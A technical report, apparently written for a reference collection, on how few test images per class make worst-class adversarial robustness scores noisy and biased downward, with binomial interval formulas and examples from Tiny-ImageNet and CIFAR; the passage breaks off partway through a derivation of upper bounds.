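# Sampling noise in worst-class robustness estimates when each class has few test images

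## Per-class robustness and the test sets on which it is measured

Worst-class robust accuracy measures how well an image classifier withstands deliberate tampering with its input pictures, on the class where it does worst. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers who train classifiers to resist tampering long compared them by a single average over all classes. Since about 2020, many have also reported the score of the weakest class, or the average over the weakest 10 or 20 per cent of classes, because a good average can hide a class with almost no protection. These scores are noisy on Tiny-ImageNet, a common benchmark with 200 classes, because it has only 50 labelled test pictures per class.

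### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would hardly notice the change. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation and limit its size, since otherwise the attacker could swap in another picture. The most common limit for small pictures is 8/255. An image file records the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, so this limit lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 steps. A Tiny-ImageNet picture, at 64 × 64 pixels and three colours, has 12,288 such values, and the attacker can change all of them. For the larger pictures of ImageNet, the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) uses a tighter limit of 4/255.

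The standard way to find a damaging perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes an attacker with full access to the network. Let $x$ be the picture, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\epsilon$ the limit. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

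Each round nudges every colour value by a small amount $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the loss, then clips anything beyond the limit. "PGD-20" means 20 rounds.

Ordinary training gives no protection against adversarial attacks. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network mislabelled roughly 7 per cent of unaltered pictures, and every picture after a PGD attack at 8/255.

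Adversarial training is the most widely used remedy. At each training step the researcher runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, then updates the network's weights $\theta$ on the altered pictures. Over $N$ training pictures this amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one colour value. A popular variant called TRADES trains on the clean pictures and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack. The sum in the formula treats all pictures alike, so a network can do well on it while failing badly on one class.

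### Robust accuracy, overall and by class

*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and standard accuracy as the same share on clean images. Per-class robust accuracy is the robust accuracy on the test images of one class.

Either figure depends on the attack. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model against several attacks. It scored 65.5 per cent against an attack that takes a single gradient step, 52.1 per cent against PGD, and 80.2 per cent against perturbations computed on a different network. A weak attack overstates robustness, because failing to find a damaging perturbation does not show that none exists. Many papers therefore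 also report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks run at standard settings, where an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

The PGD average of 52.1 per cent in that experiment breaks down as follows, from the weakest class to the strongest:

| Class | Cat | Deer | Dog | Bird | Frog | Horse | Ship | Airplane | Truck | Automobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
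| Robust accuracy (%) | 25.3 | 36.7 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 57.4 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 66.8 | 71.6 |

Other groups report similar results. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) report an average robust accuracy of 51 per cent on CIFAR-10, with 74 per cent for the best class and 23 per cent for the worst. Across the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, their average was 28 per cent and the worst class scored zero. For cats on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues measured 17 per cent, and Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, measured 21.2 per cent. These studies used different networks, training recipes and attacks, so the spread from 17 to 25 per cent is weak evidence about which recipe is better. But cats certainly do far worse than cars or ships, because CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and chance in the choice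 of images cannot produce gaps of 40 or 50 points.

Much of the weakness seems to lie in the classes themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, trained robust classifiers on five classes at a time. Using the same cat images, they found that cats were the weakest class when the other four classes were animals and the strongest when none of them were. Tian and colleagues likewise found that most confusions under attack happen between similar classes, such as cat and dog. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, compared five adversarially trained networks of different design on ImageNet and found nearly the same pattern of strong and weak classes in all of them (a cosine similarity above 0.92, where 1 means identical patterns).

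A class can also have a low robust score partly because it is hard to recognise even without an attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, plotted clean accuracy beside accuracy under AutoAttack for each CIFAR-10 class. Cats had the lowest accuracy on both measures, but accuracy on deer fell the most under attack. Worst-class robust accuracy does not separate errors the model already makes on clean images from those the attack causes.

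### The safety argument

The reason to look at the worst class is safety. Pethick and colleagues compare it to the weakest link in a chain. A system that reads street signs might be right 99 per cent of the time on average and still never recognise a stop sign, so a car that relies on it would fail to stop at those signs. Benz and colleagues add that an attacker who knows which class is weak can target it, and in a self-driving car that class might be "human".

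These arguments support different measures. An engineer who is concerned about stop signs should measure robust accuracy on stop signs, whether or not they are the weakest class. The minimum over all classes is useful when the attacker can choose the target, or when nobody knows beforehand which class will matter. Tiny-ImageNet's classes include lemons, teapots and volleyballs, which are not safety-critical. A worst-class score on such a benchmark is evidence about whether a training method tends to leave some class vulnerable, and so might do the same in a system where the classes are road users.

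### Training methods that aim at the weak classes

Most methods for improving robustness on the weak classes change how much each class counts during training, or how strong an attack is used on each class. The eight methods below recur in later sections. An "epoch" is one pass through the training data.

- FRL (Fair Robust Learning, 2021), from Xu and colleagues, fine-tunes an already robust model, adjusting the loss weight and perturbation limit of classes whose error is well above the average.
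- CFOL (class focused online learning, 2023), from Pethick and colleagues, draws training pictures more often from the classes on which the model is currently doing badly.
- WAT (worst-class adversarial training), for which Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, give the algorithm, resets the class weights after every epoch according to the loss each class has run up on a validation set.
- *CFA* (2023) gives each class its own attack settings during training and also changes how the method averages the network's weights over time.
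- DAFA (2024), from Lee and colleagues, sets loss weights and perturbation limits by the similarity between classes, so that a hard class gains mainly at the expense of its near neighbours.
- FAAL (2024), from Zhang and colleagues, computes for each batch of pictures the class weights that make the loss as bad as possible, within a set distance of equal weights, and trains on those.
- ABSLD, the method of *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), trains a model on the output probabilities of a teacher model and adjusts those probabilities to narrow the gap between classes.
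- CODAT (2025), from Zhi and colleagues, also trains against the worst-case class weights, but obtains them from an exact formula and builds that formula into the training objective.

The gains are large on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Pethick and colleagues, CFOL raised worst-class robustness from 23.5 to 32.0 per cent, while the average fell from 51.4 to 50.1. Some later research concerns auditing rather than training. *GF-Score* (2026) offers a way to quantify the differences between classes in a finished model without retraining it or running attacks.

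### How many test pictures each class has

A score for one class rests only on that class's pictures, and benchmarks differ greatly in how many they provide.

| Dataset | Classes | Evaluation images per class | Evaluation images in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 800 | 8,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 50 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |

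CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet each have 10,000 evaluation images, so overall scores are computed from the same number of images. But Tiny-ImageNet has only a twentieth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. Evaluations can use even fewer because strong attacks are slow. *RobustBench* evaluates ImageNet models on a fixed random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 images, which is ample for an average but leaves about five images per class.

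Tiny-ImageNet began as coursework at Stanford University. It has 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images per class. The test images are of little use to most researchers because their labels are not public. notebook.community's *TinyImageNet and Ensembles*, a copy of a Stanford course exercise, notes that the course staff withheld the labels, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* gives every test image the placeholder label −1. Students sent their predictions to an evaluation server, which fed a course leaderboard. Such a server suits a contest on overall accuracy, but measuring per-class accuracy under attack requires the labels themselves, both to craft the perturbations and to sort the results by class.

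Papers therefore use the 10,000 labelled validation images as their test set. For example, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026), which concerns a different kind of attack, reports its results on the official validation split. Researchers also usually test on the validation images of ImageNet, whose contest organisers released 50,000 of them with labels but kept back the test labels.

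In machine learning, a validation set normally means labelled images that researchers keep out of training and use for choices such as which checkpoint (the saved weights at one point in training) to keep. When the official validation images serve as the test set, researchers have to take a separate validation set from the training data. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) describes such a split, with 50 images per class taken at random from the training images. From here on, "validation set" has only this ordinary sense, and the 50 official validation images per class are called test images.

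### Notation

Let $K$ be the number of classes and $n$ the number of test images in each. Fix one trained model and one attack. Let $s_{k,i}$ equal 1 if the model classifies image $i$ of class $k$ correctly after the attack, and 0 if it does not. The measured robust accuracy of class $k$, and of the model overall, are

$$\hat p_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{k,i}, \qquad \hat p_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k$$

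Here $\hat p_k$ is the measured rate, and $p_k$ is the true rate, meaning the robust accuracy that this same model would have on class $k$ given unlimited test images under the same attack. The difference $\hat p_k - p_k$ is sampling noise. Li and Liu make the same distinction in their notation between accuracy on the distribution that the images come from and accuracy on a particular test set.

Worst-class robust accuracy is the smallest of the $K$ measured rates:

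$$\hat p_{\min} = \min_{1\le k\le K}\hat p_k$$

For worst-fraction robust accuracy, sort the rates from lowest to highest, $\hat p_{(1)} \le \hat p_{(2)} \le \dots \le \hat p_{(K)}$, choose a fraction $\alpha$ such as 0.2, and average the lowest $m = \alpha K$ of them:

$$\hat p_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat p_{(j)}$$

With $m = 1$ this is the worst class again, and with $m = K$ it is the overall robust accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 results of Tian and colleagues above, the worst class is cat at 25.3 per cent. The worst 20 per cent of classes are cat and deer, which average (25.3 + 36.7)/2 = 31.0 per cent. Pethick and colleagues report 23.5 per cent for the worst class of their baseline model and 24.0 per cent for the worst 20 per cent, so the second-worst class is at 2 × 24.0 − 23.5 = 24.5 per cent. On Tiny-ImageNet the worst 20 per cent comprises 40 classes and 2,000 images, while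 the worst class has 50 images.

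## How precisely 50 images measure one class

Suppose an engineer has one finished model and one attack, and chooses the teapot class before any testing. Tiny-ImageNet's 50 test images of teapots give a measured rate $\hat p$, which will differ somewhat from the true rate $p$. Choosing the class beforehand avoids the selection bias that picking the lowest-scoring class would add to the noise, and fixing the model leaves out training variation. Figures below without a named source were calculated for this report from the formulas shown.

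### The binomial model

Under a given attack, each image either survives, meaning that the model still labels it correctly, or does not. Chance comes in through the choice of test images: other photographs of teapots could have ended up among the 50. If the dataset's makers drew them independently from a large pool in which a share $p$ would survive, then the number of survivors $X$ follows the binomial distribution:

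$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$$

Some teapots are easier to recognise than others, but that does not spoil the formula, since $p$ is an average over the whole pool.

With $p = 0.2$ and $n = 50$, the expected number of survivors is 10, but the chance of getting exactly 10 is 14 per cent. In 95 per cent of draws the count lies between 5 and 15, so a class with a true rate of 20 per cent will usually score between 10 and 30 per cent.

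The standard error puts this spread into one number. Each image contributes $s_i$, which is 0 or 1, so $s_i^2 = s_i$ and its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of independent images add up, which gives $X$ a variance of $np(1-p)$. Dividing $X$ by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, and the square root is the standard error of the measured rate:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

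| True rate | n = 5 | n = 25 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 17.9 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 22.4 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The entries are in percentage points. The standard error is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so halving it requires four times as many images. At a true rate of 20 per cent, a standard error of one point would require 1,600 images of that class, 32 times as many as Tiny-ImageNet has. The overall robust accuracy, computed from all 10,000 images, has a standard error of about 0.4 points when it is near 25 per cent.

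With 50 images, the score for one class can only be a multiple of 2 per cent, so a 2-point difference between two models on that class is a difference of one image.

The independence assumption may not hold. Several photographs of the same teapot would tend to survive or fail together, so they would carry less information than the same number of independent images. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated language model evaluations with groups of related questions and found that methods assuming independent questions gave error bars that were too narrow. If Tiny-ImageNet has many near-duplicates within a class, the standard errors above are too small.

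### Why the usual interval fails near zero

A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a rule that should capture the true rate in 95 out of 100 repeated test sets. The share that it actually captures is its coverage. The textbook rule treats the binomial distribution as a normal (bell-shaped) curve and puts the measured rate in place of the unknown true one:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

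For 10 survivors out of 50, the 95 per cent normal-approximation interval is 8.9 to 31.1 per cent, which is reasonable. For 1 survivor it is −1.9 to 5.9 per cent, which includes impossible negative values. For 0 survivors the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that no image of the class could ever survive.

If a class has a true rate of 2 per cent, the chance that none of its 50 images survives is $0.98^{50}$, or 36 per cent, and whenever that happens the interval misses the true rate. The nominal 95 per cent interval therefore has a coverage of about 64 per cent. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that for any fixed number of observations, the coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches zero.

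Brown and colleagues also show that the problem isn't confined to extreme rates. With 100 observations, the number of test images per class on CIFAR-100, the normal interval's coverage is 95.2 per cent at a true rate of 10.6 per cent and 91.1 per cent at 10.7 per cent. Coverage jumps because the count can only be a whole number, so a tiny change in the true rate can put that rate outside the interval for one of the likely counts. Some textbooks allow the normal interval with 50 or more observations unless the rate is very small, advice that Brown and colleagues call "patently misleading".

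The same failure occurs in current AI evaluation. Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 100 per cent and simulated test sets of up to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results repeatedly to estimate their spread, also did badly on small test sets. If all 50 observed results are failures, every resample is also 50 failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues add that a large benchmark made of distinct sub-tasks should be treated as many small samples. The same reasoning applies to a 10,000-image test set with 200 classes.

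### Two better intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but uses it differently. It asks which true rates would make the observed result unsurprising, and works out the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the measured one. The interval contains every $p$ for which

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

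$$\frac{X+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

For 10 survivors out of 50, the centre is (10 + 1.92)/(50 + 3.84) = 22.1 per cent and the second term is 10.9 points, so the interval runs from 11.2 to 33.0 per cent. It extends further above the measured 20 per cent than below it, because a rate near zero has less room for error on the lower side.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. Its lower end is the true rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. Its upper end is the rate at which a count that low or lower would have the same probability. With no survivors the upper end has a simple form:

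$$(1-p)^{50}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.025^{1/50}=0.071$$

| Survivors out of 50 | Measured rate (%) | Normal (%) | Wilson (%) | Clopper–Pearson (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 7.1 | 0 to 7.1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1.9 to 5.9 | 0.4 to 10.5 | 0.1 to 10.6 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.4 to 9.4 | 1.1 to 13.5 | 0.5 to 13.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.7 to 18.3 | 4.3 to 21.4 | 3.3 to 21.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 8.9 to 31.1 | 11.2 to 33.0 | 10.0 to 33.7 |
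| 25 | 50 | 36.1 to 63.9 | 36.6 to 63.4 | 35.5 to 64.5 |

So a class that scores zero may still have a true rate of about 7 per cent. A true rate of 3 per cent would produce a zero score 22 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-100, where Pethick and colleagues found a class with a score of zero, the Wilson limit for 0 out of 100 is 3.7 per cent, and it would be 0.4 per cent for 0 out of 1,000. (These limits assume a class named in advance, which a worst class is not.)

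Clopper–Pearson guarantees coverage of at least 95 per cent, but its coverage is often higher than that, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". For 40 observations or fewer, they recommend Wilson or a closely related Bayesian interval. Above 40, they find those two and the Agresti–Coull interval much alike, and prefer Agresti–Coull for its simplicity, since it only requires adding two successes and two failures before applying the textbook formula. For 10 out of 50, it gives 11.1 to 33.3 per cent. For 0 out of 50, however, its lower limit is below zero, so Wilson is the better default for weak classes. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson to Clopper–Pearson, and note that the SciPy software library includes both.

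The Wilson interval has its own flaw when the true rate is very close to zero. If only one image survives, the interval's lower end is slightly too high, and Brown and colleagues show that coverage can drop to about 84 per cent for true rates near $0.18/n$, or 0.35 per cent with 50 images. They suggest lowering that end to $0.051/n$, about 0.1 per cent here. The flaw hardly matters when asking whether a class is at 5 or 15 per cent, but it might matter when claiming that a class has any robustness at all.

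CFOL raised robust accuracy on the weakest CIFAR-10 class from 23.5 to 32.0 per cent. With 1,000 images, the Wilson interval around the lower figure is 21.0 to 26.2 per cent, which excludes the improved score. With 50 images, the nearest possible score to 23.5 per cent is 24 per cent, or 12 images classified correctly under attack, and the interval of 14 to 37 per cent is wide enough to include a gain as large as CFOL's.

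### Attack error is a different problem

All of these intervals concern the true rate under the attack that the researcher ran. A stronger attack might break more images. Write $p_A$ for the true rate under the attack used and $p^*$ for the true rate under the best possible attack within the same limit. The total error then splits in two:

$$\hat p-p^*=\underbrace{(\hat p-p_A)}_{\text{sampling noise}}+\underbrace{(p_A-p^*)}_{\text{attack error}}$$

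Sampling noise can make the estimate too high or too low, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. Attack error can only make the estimate too high, since no attack can beat the best one, and it doesn't shrink with more images. Xiao and Zheng give the extreme example of several defences that hid the gradients attackers rely on. When other researchers found ways to estimate those gradients, some of the defences fell to 0 per cent accuracy. Adding test images would not have exposed this weakness under the original attacks.

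Running two attacks on the same images separates the two errors fairly well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four robust ImageNet classifiers on one random sample of 1,000 images. Switching from a 100-step PGD attack to AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the weakest classifier from 46.5 to 42.2 per cent, and that of the strongest from 63.9 to 62.3. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but the drops are more certain because both attacks were run on the same images. If AutoAttack succeeded on every image that PGD did, the weakest classifier's drop of 4.3 points comes from 43 additional images and has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

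The drop can be larger on weak classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered the average robust accuracy of a network with standard adversarial training from 49.3 to 46.4 per cent, and its worst-class accuracy from 21.0 to 16.8. PGD, the weaker attack, evidently overstates robustness more for some training methods than for others. CFA's worst class lost 6.6 points (33.3 to 26.7) and FRL's lost 3.6 (31.7 to 28.1), so CFA was ahead under PGD and FRL under AutoAttack. Neither lead is much more than one standard error, so the ranking is doubtful under both attacks.

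The same experiments tested RSLAD, the distillation method on which ABSLD builds, on Tiny-ImageNet. Its average accuracy over the worst 10 per cent of classes was 4.1 per cent under PGD and 0.9 per cent under AutoAttack. The worst 20 classes, which may differ between the attacks, have 1,000 images in total, so RSLAD classified 41 images correctly under PGD and 9 under AutoAttack. For a model this weak, the choice of attack determines whether the worst classes appear slightly robust or almost not robust at all.

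### Strong attacks on fewer images

Because strong attacks are slow, researchers often run them on only part of the test set. Compared with running a weaker attack on every image, this lowers attack error but raises sampling noise. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, used a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images and 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. Wang reports that the shorter attack fails on some borderline images, leaving scores about 0.5 points above those on the *RobustBench* leaderboard.

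A quarter of the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 test set is 2,500 images, or about 250 per class on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, Wang used five per class. At a true rate of 20 per cent, the standard error for one class is 2.5 points with 250 images, 8.0 with 25 and 17.9 with five, all far larger than the half point of attack error. A class that scores 0 out of 5 could have a true rate as high as 43 per cent by the Wilson limit. Using a quarter of the Tiny-ImageNet test set would leave 12 or 13 images per class and a standard error of about 11 points.

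Wang compares only overall accuracy, for which 2,500 images give a standard error of about one point. Wang also argues that the shorter attack does not affect comparisons because every model faced the same one. That holds only if the shorter attack helps all models equally, and the CFA and FRL figures above suggest that it may not.

Other recent evaluations also have few images per class. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tests its attacks on the *RobustBench* sample of ImageNet, again with about five images per class. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) takes exactly one image from each ImageNet class and counts it only if the model classifies it correctly before the attack. The sample of 1,000 images in Reznik and colleagues also averages one per class, but it was drawn without regard to class, so about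 360 of the 1,000 classes would be expected to have no image. None of these studies was meant to measure single classes, and their samples suit the averages they report, but they have too few images per class to give a meaningful worst-class figure.

A researcher can save time on weak classes by running a quick attack on every image and the slow attack only on the survivors, since one successful attack is enough to fail an image. RSLAD averaged 24.7 per cent accuracy under PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, so about 2,470 of the 10,000 images would need the slow attack. In a class with 10 survivors, the slow attack would run on only 10 images, but the class's score would still be based on all 50.

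## Why the lowest of many noisy scores is too low

The intervals so far were for a class that the engineer named before testing, whereas a worst-class score belongs to whichever class scored lowest in the test. Among 200 classes, some will by chance have an unusually hard set of 50 images, and the lowest score tends to come from one of them. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) describes the general problem, known as the winner's curse. A candidate is most likely to win when its estimate happens to be unusually high, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. Selecting the lowest score instead makes the estimate too low on average. Figures without a named source again come from direct calculation with the formulas shown.

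### Two hundred equal classes

Suppose every Tiny-ImageNet class has a true rate of 20 per cent. No class is weaker than any other, so the true worst-class robust accuracy is also 20 per cent. Let $X_k$ be the number of class $k$'s 50 images that survive the attack. The counts are independent, since no image belongs to two classes, and the lowest count exceeds $x$ only if all 200 counts do:

$$P\big(\min_k X_k > x\big)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(X_k>x)=\big(1-F(x)\big)^{K}$$

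Here $F(x)$ is the binomial probability that one class has $x$ survivors or fewer. For $x = 3$ it is 0.0057, so any given class is very unlikely to score 6 per cent or less. But the chance that all 200 classes score above 6 per cent is only $0.9943^{200}$, or 32 per cent. In the other 68 per cent of test sets, at least one class scores 6 per cent or less.

| Lowest count out of 50 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
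|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class score (%) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 or more |
| Probability (%) | 0.3 | 3.5 | 18.9 | 45.2 | 29.8 | 2.4 |

The expected lowest count is the sum of the probabilities of exceeding 0, 1, 2 and so on:

$$E\big[\min_k X_k\big]=\sum_{x=0}^{n-1}\big(1-F(x)\big)^{K}=0.997+0.962+0.773+0.322+0.024+\dots=3.08$$

That is 6.2 per cent of 50 images, nearly 14 points below the true rate of 20 per cent. A 95 per cent Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval around the worst score contains the true rate only when the lowest count is at least 5, which happens in 2.4 per cent of test sets.

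The direction of the error does not depend on the classes being equal. Let $j$ be the class with the lowest true rate. In every test set the lowest score is at most the score of class $j$, so the same holds on average:

$$E\big[\min_k \hat p_k\big]\;\le\;E[\hat p_j]=p_j=\min_k p_k$$

The two sides are equal only if class $j$ always has the lowest score, alone or tied. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the corresponding upward bias for the highest of several estimates. This bias also makes the best of many checkpoints look better than it is.

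The bias depends on the number of classes and the number of images in each. The table below gives the expected worst-class score when every class has a true rate of 20 per cent. Its last two rows describe hypothetical test sets.

| Test set | Classes | Images per class | Expected worst-class score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 18.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 10.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 50 | 6.2 |
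| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 4.2 |
| Few classes, few images | 10 | 50 | 11.7 |
| Many classes, many images | 200 | 1,000 | 16.6 |

Most of the difference between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet comes from the number of images per class. Going from 1,000 images per class to 50 lowers the expected lowest score among ten classes from 18.1 to 11.7 per cent, while going from 10 classes to 200 at 1,000 images each lowers it only to 16.6. If scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 10 equally robust classes would on average be 1.5 standard errors below the true value, compared with 2.7 for 200 classes and 3.2 for 1,000. Each added class therefore has a smaller effect, but the standard error itself is large when a class has few images.

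The same problem arises when measuring fairness between groups of people. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. The measured gap between the best and worst groups was too large on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. Similarly, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet each divide 10,000 images among more classes than the last. Two models with the same true worst-class accuracy could therefore have measured worst-class scores of 18 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 6 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet.

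No formula removes the bias completely. Van Hasselt cites proofs that no unbiased estimator of the highest true mean exists for normal and many other distributions. No unbiased estimator of the lowest true rate can be computed from survivor counts either, because the expected value of anything computed from the counts is a polynomial in the true rates. Polynomials are smooth, but the minimum of the true rates has a corner wherever two classes tie for lowest.

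### When the classes differ

Classes that are all equally robust are an extreme case, and real classes differ. In *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023), the size of the bias depends on how close the leading options are to each other, relative to the sampling noise. The main example is a US trial of job training for school dropouts at 13 sites. In simulations based on the trial, the usual 95 per cent interval for the best-looking site contained its true effect only about 80 per cent of the time. But in the actual data, the best site, in San Jose, was more than $6,500 ahead of its control group and far ahead of the other sites, and the recommended corrections changed its estimate by at most $3.

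The same thing happens with image classes. The table shows four hypothetical models tested on 200 classes with 50 images each.

| True rates | True worst class (%) | Expected worst-class score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One class at 5%, the rest at 30% | 5 | 5.0 |
| One class at 10%, the rest at 20% | 10 | 5.7 |
| All classes at 20% | 20 | 6.2 |
| All classes at 25% | 25 | 9.6 |

In the first row, the weak class nearly always has the lowest score, so the bias almost disappears, although the score still has a standard error of about 3 points. In the second row, many other classes have true rates close to that of the weak class, and any of them may score lower because its test images happen to be harder. The second and third rows show that doubling the worst class's true rate raises the expected score by only half a point.

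This bias can hide most of the gain from a training method that aims to even out the classes. Suppose a baseline model matches the first row and a fairer method matches the last. The true worst-class accuracy rises by 20 points, from 5 to 25 per cent, but the expected score rises by less than 5 points. The minimum is most biased when class accuracies are close together, as they are under the fairer method. The bias therefore does not cancel when the two methods are compared on the same test set.

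The downward bias nearly vanishes when scores are measured precisely. In *Inference for Losers*, Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out that low-ranked entries in league tables are biased downward. They simulated rankings of 50 US regions by how well children from poorer families do later in life. With noisy estimates, based on families who had moved, scores at the bottom were too low and the usual confidence intervals missed the true value too often. With much more precise estimates from larger samples, the typical error was close to zero at every rank, and the intervals contained the true value at least 90 per cent of the time. Worst-class scores on CIFAR-10 are closer to the precise case, and those on Tiny-ImageNet are closer to the noisy one.

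### Scores stuck at zero

A score cannot fall below zero, and on a hard benchmark the worst class often reaches it. The chance that at least one class has no survivors is

$$P\big(\min_k X_k=0\big)=1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}\big(1-(1-p_k)^{n}\big)$$

Suppose ten of the 200 classes have a true rate of 1 per cent. The worst-class score is zero in more than 99.9 per cent of test sets. If a better method raises those ten rates to 3 per cent, the score is still zero in 91 per cent of test sets, and at 5 per cent it is zero in 55 per cent. Including the other 190 classes could only increase the chance of a zero. A paper comparing the two methods would probably report 0 for both, so a reader could not tell whether the new method had helped.

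Under AutoAttack, RSLAD correctly classified nine images across its worst 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, so at least 11 of those classes had none. The worst-class score would stay at zero until a new method correctly classified at least one image in each of them. Averaging over several bad classes avoids this problem because each additional correctly classified image then counts toward the score.

More images per class help only if the true rates are above zero. With 1,000 images, a class with a true rate of 1 per cent would almost certainly score above zero, while a class that the attack always defeats would still correctly score zero.

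### Bounds on the true minimum

A confidence bound can still say something about $p_{\min}$, the lowest true rate of any class. The lower and upper bounds need different treatment.

The usual one-sided 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson limit for the lowest-scoring class serves as a lower bound, with no correction for the number of classes. The limit for the truly worst class, $j$, lies above $p_j$ in at most 5 per cent of test sets. The limit for the lowest-scoring class is never higher than that for class $j$, so it exceeds $p_j$ at most as often. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, give the general principle, which they credit to Berger (1982). To reject the hypothesis that at least one class is below some rate, a tester must reject it for each of the 200 classes separately, so a lucky result in one test is not enough.

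The drawback is that the bound is often very low. A worst score of 3 out of 50 gives a lower bound of 1.7 per cent. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that every class has a true rate of at least 5 per cent, an engineer needs at least 6 survivors out of 50 in every class, which is a worst-class score of at least 12 per cent. If all 200 classes had a true rate of 20 per cent, they would almost never all reach 6 survivors. If they all had a true rate of 30 per cent, they would all reach it 87 per cent of the time.

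An upper bound does need a correction, because with many classes there are many chances for one of them to score too low. Suppose the worst class has 0 survivors. For a class named in advance, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit would be 5.8 per cent. For the worst of $K$ classes, the bound is the rate $p$ at which a zero somewhere would still have a 5 per cent probability if every class had that rate:

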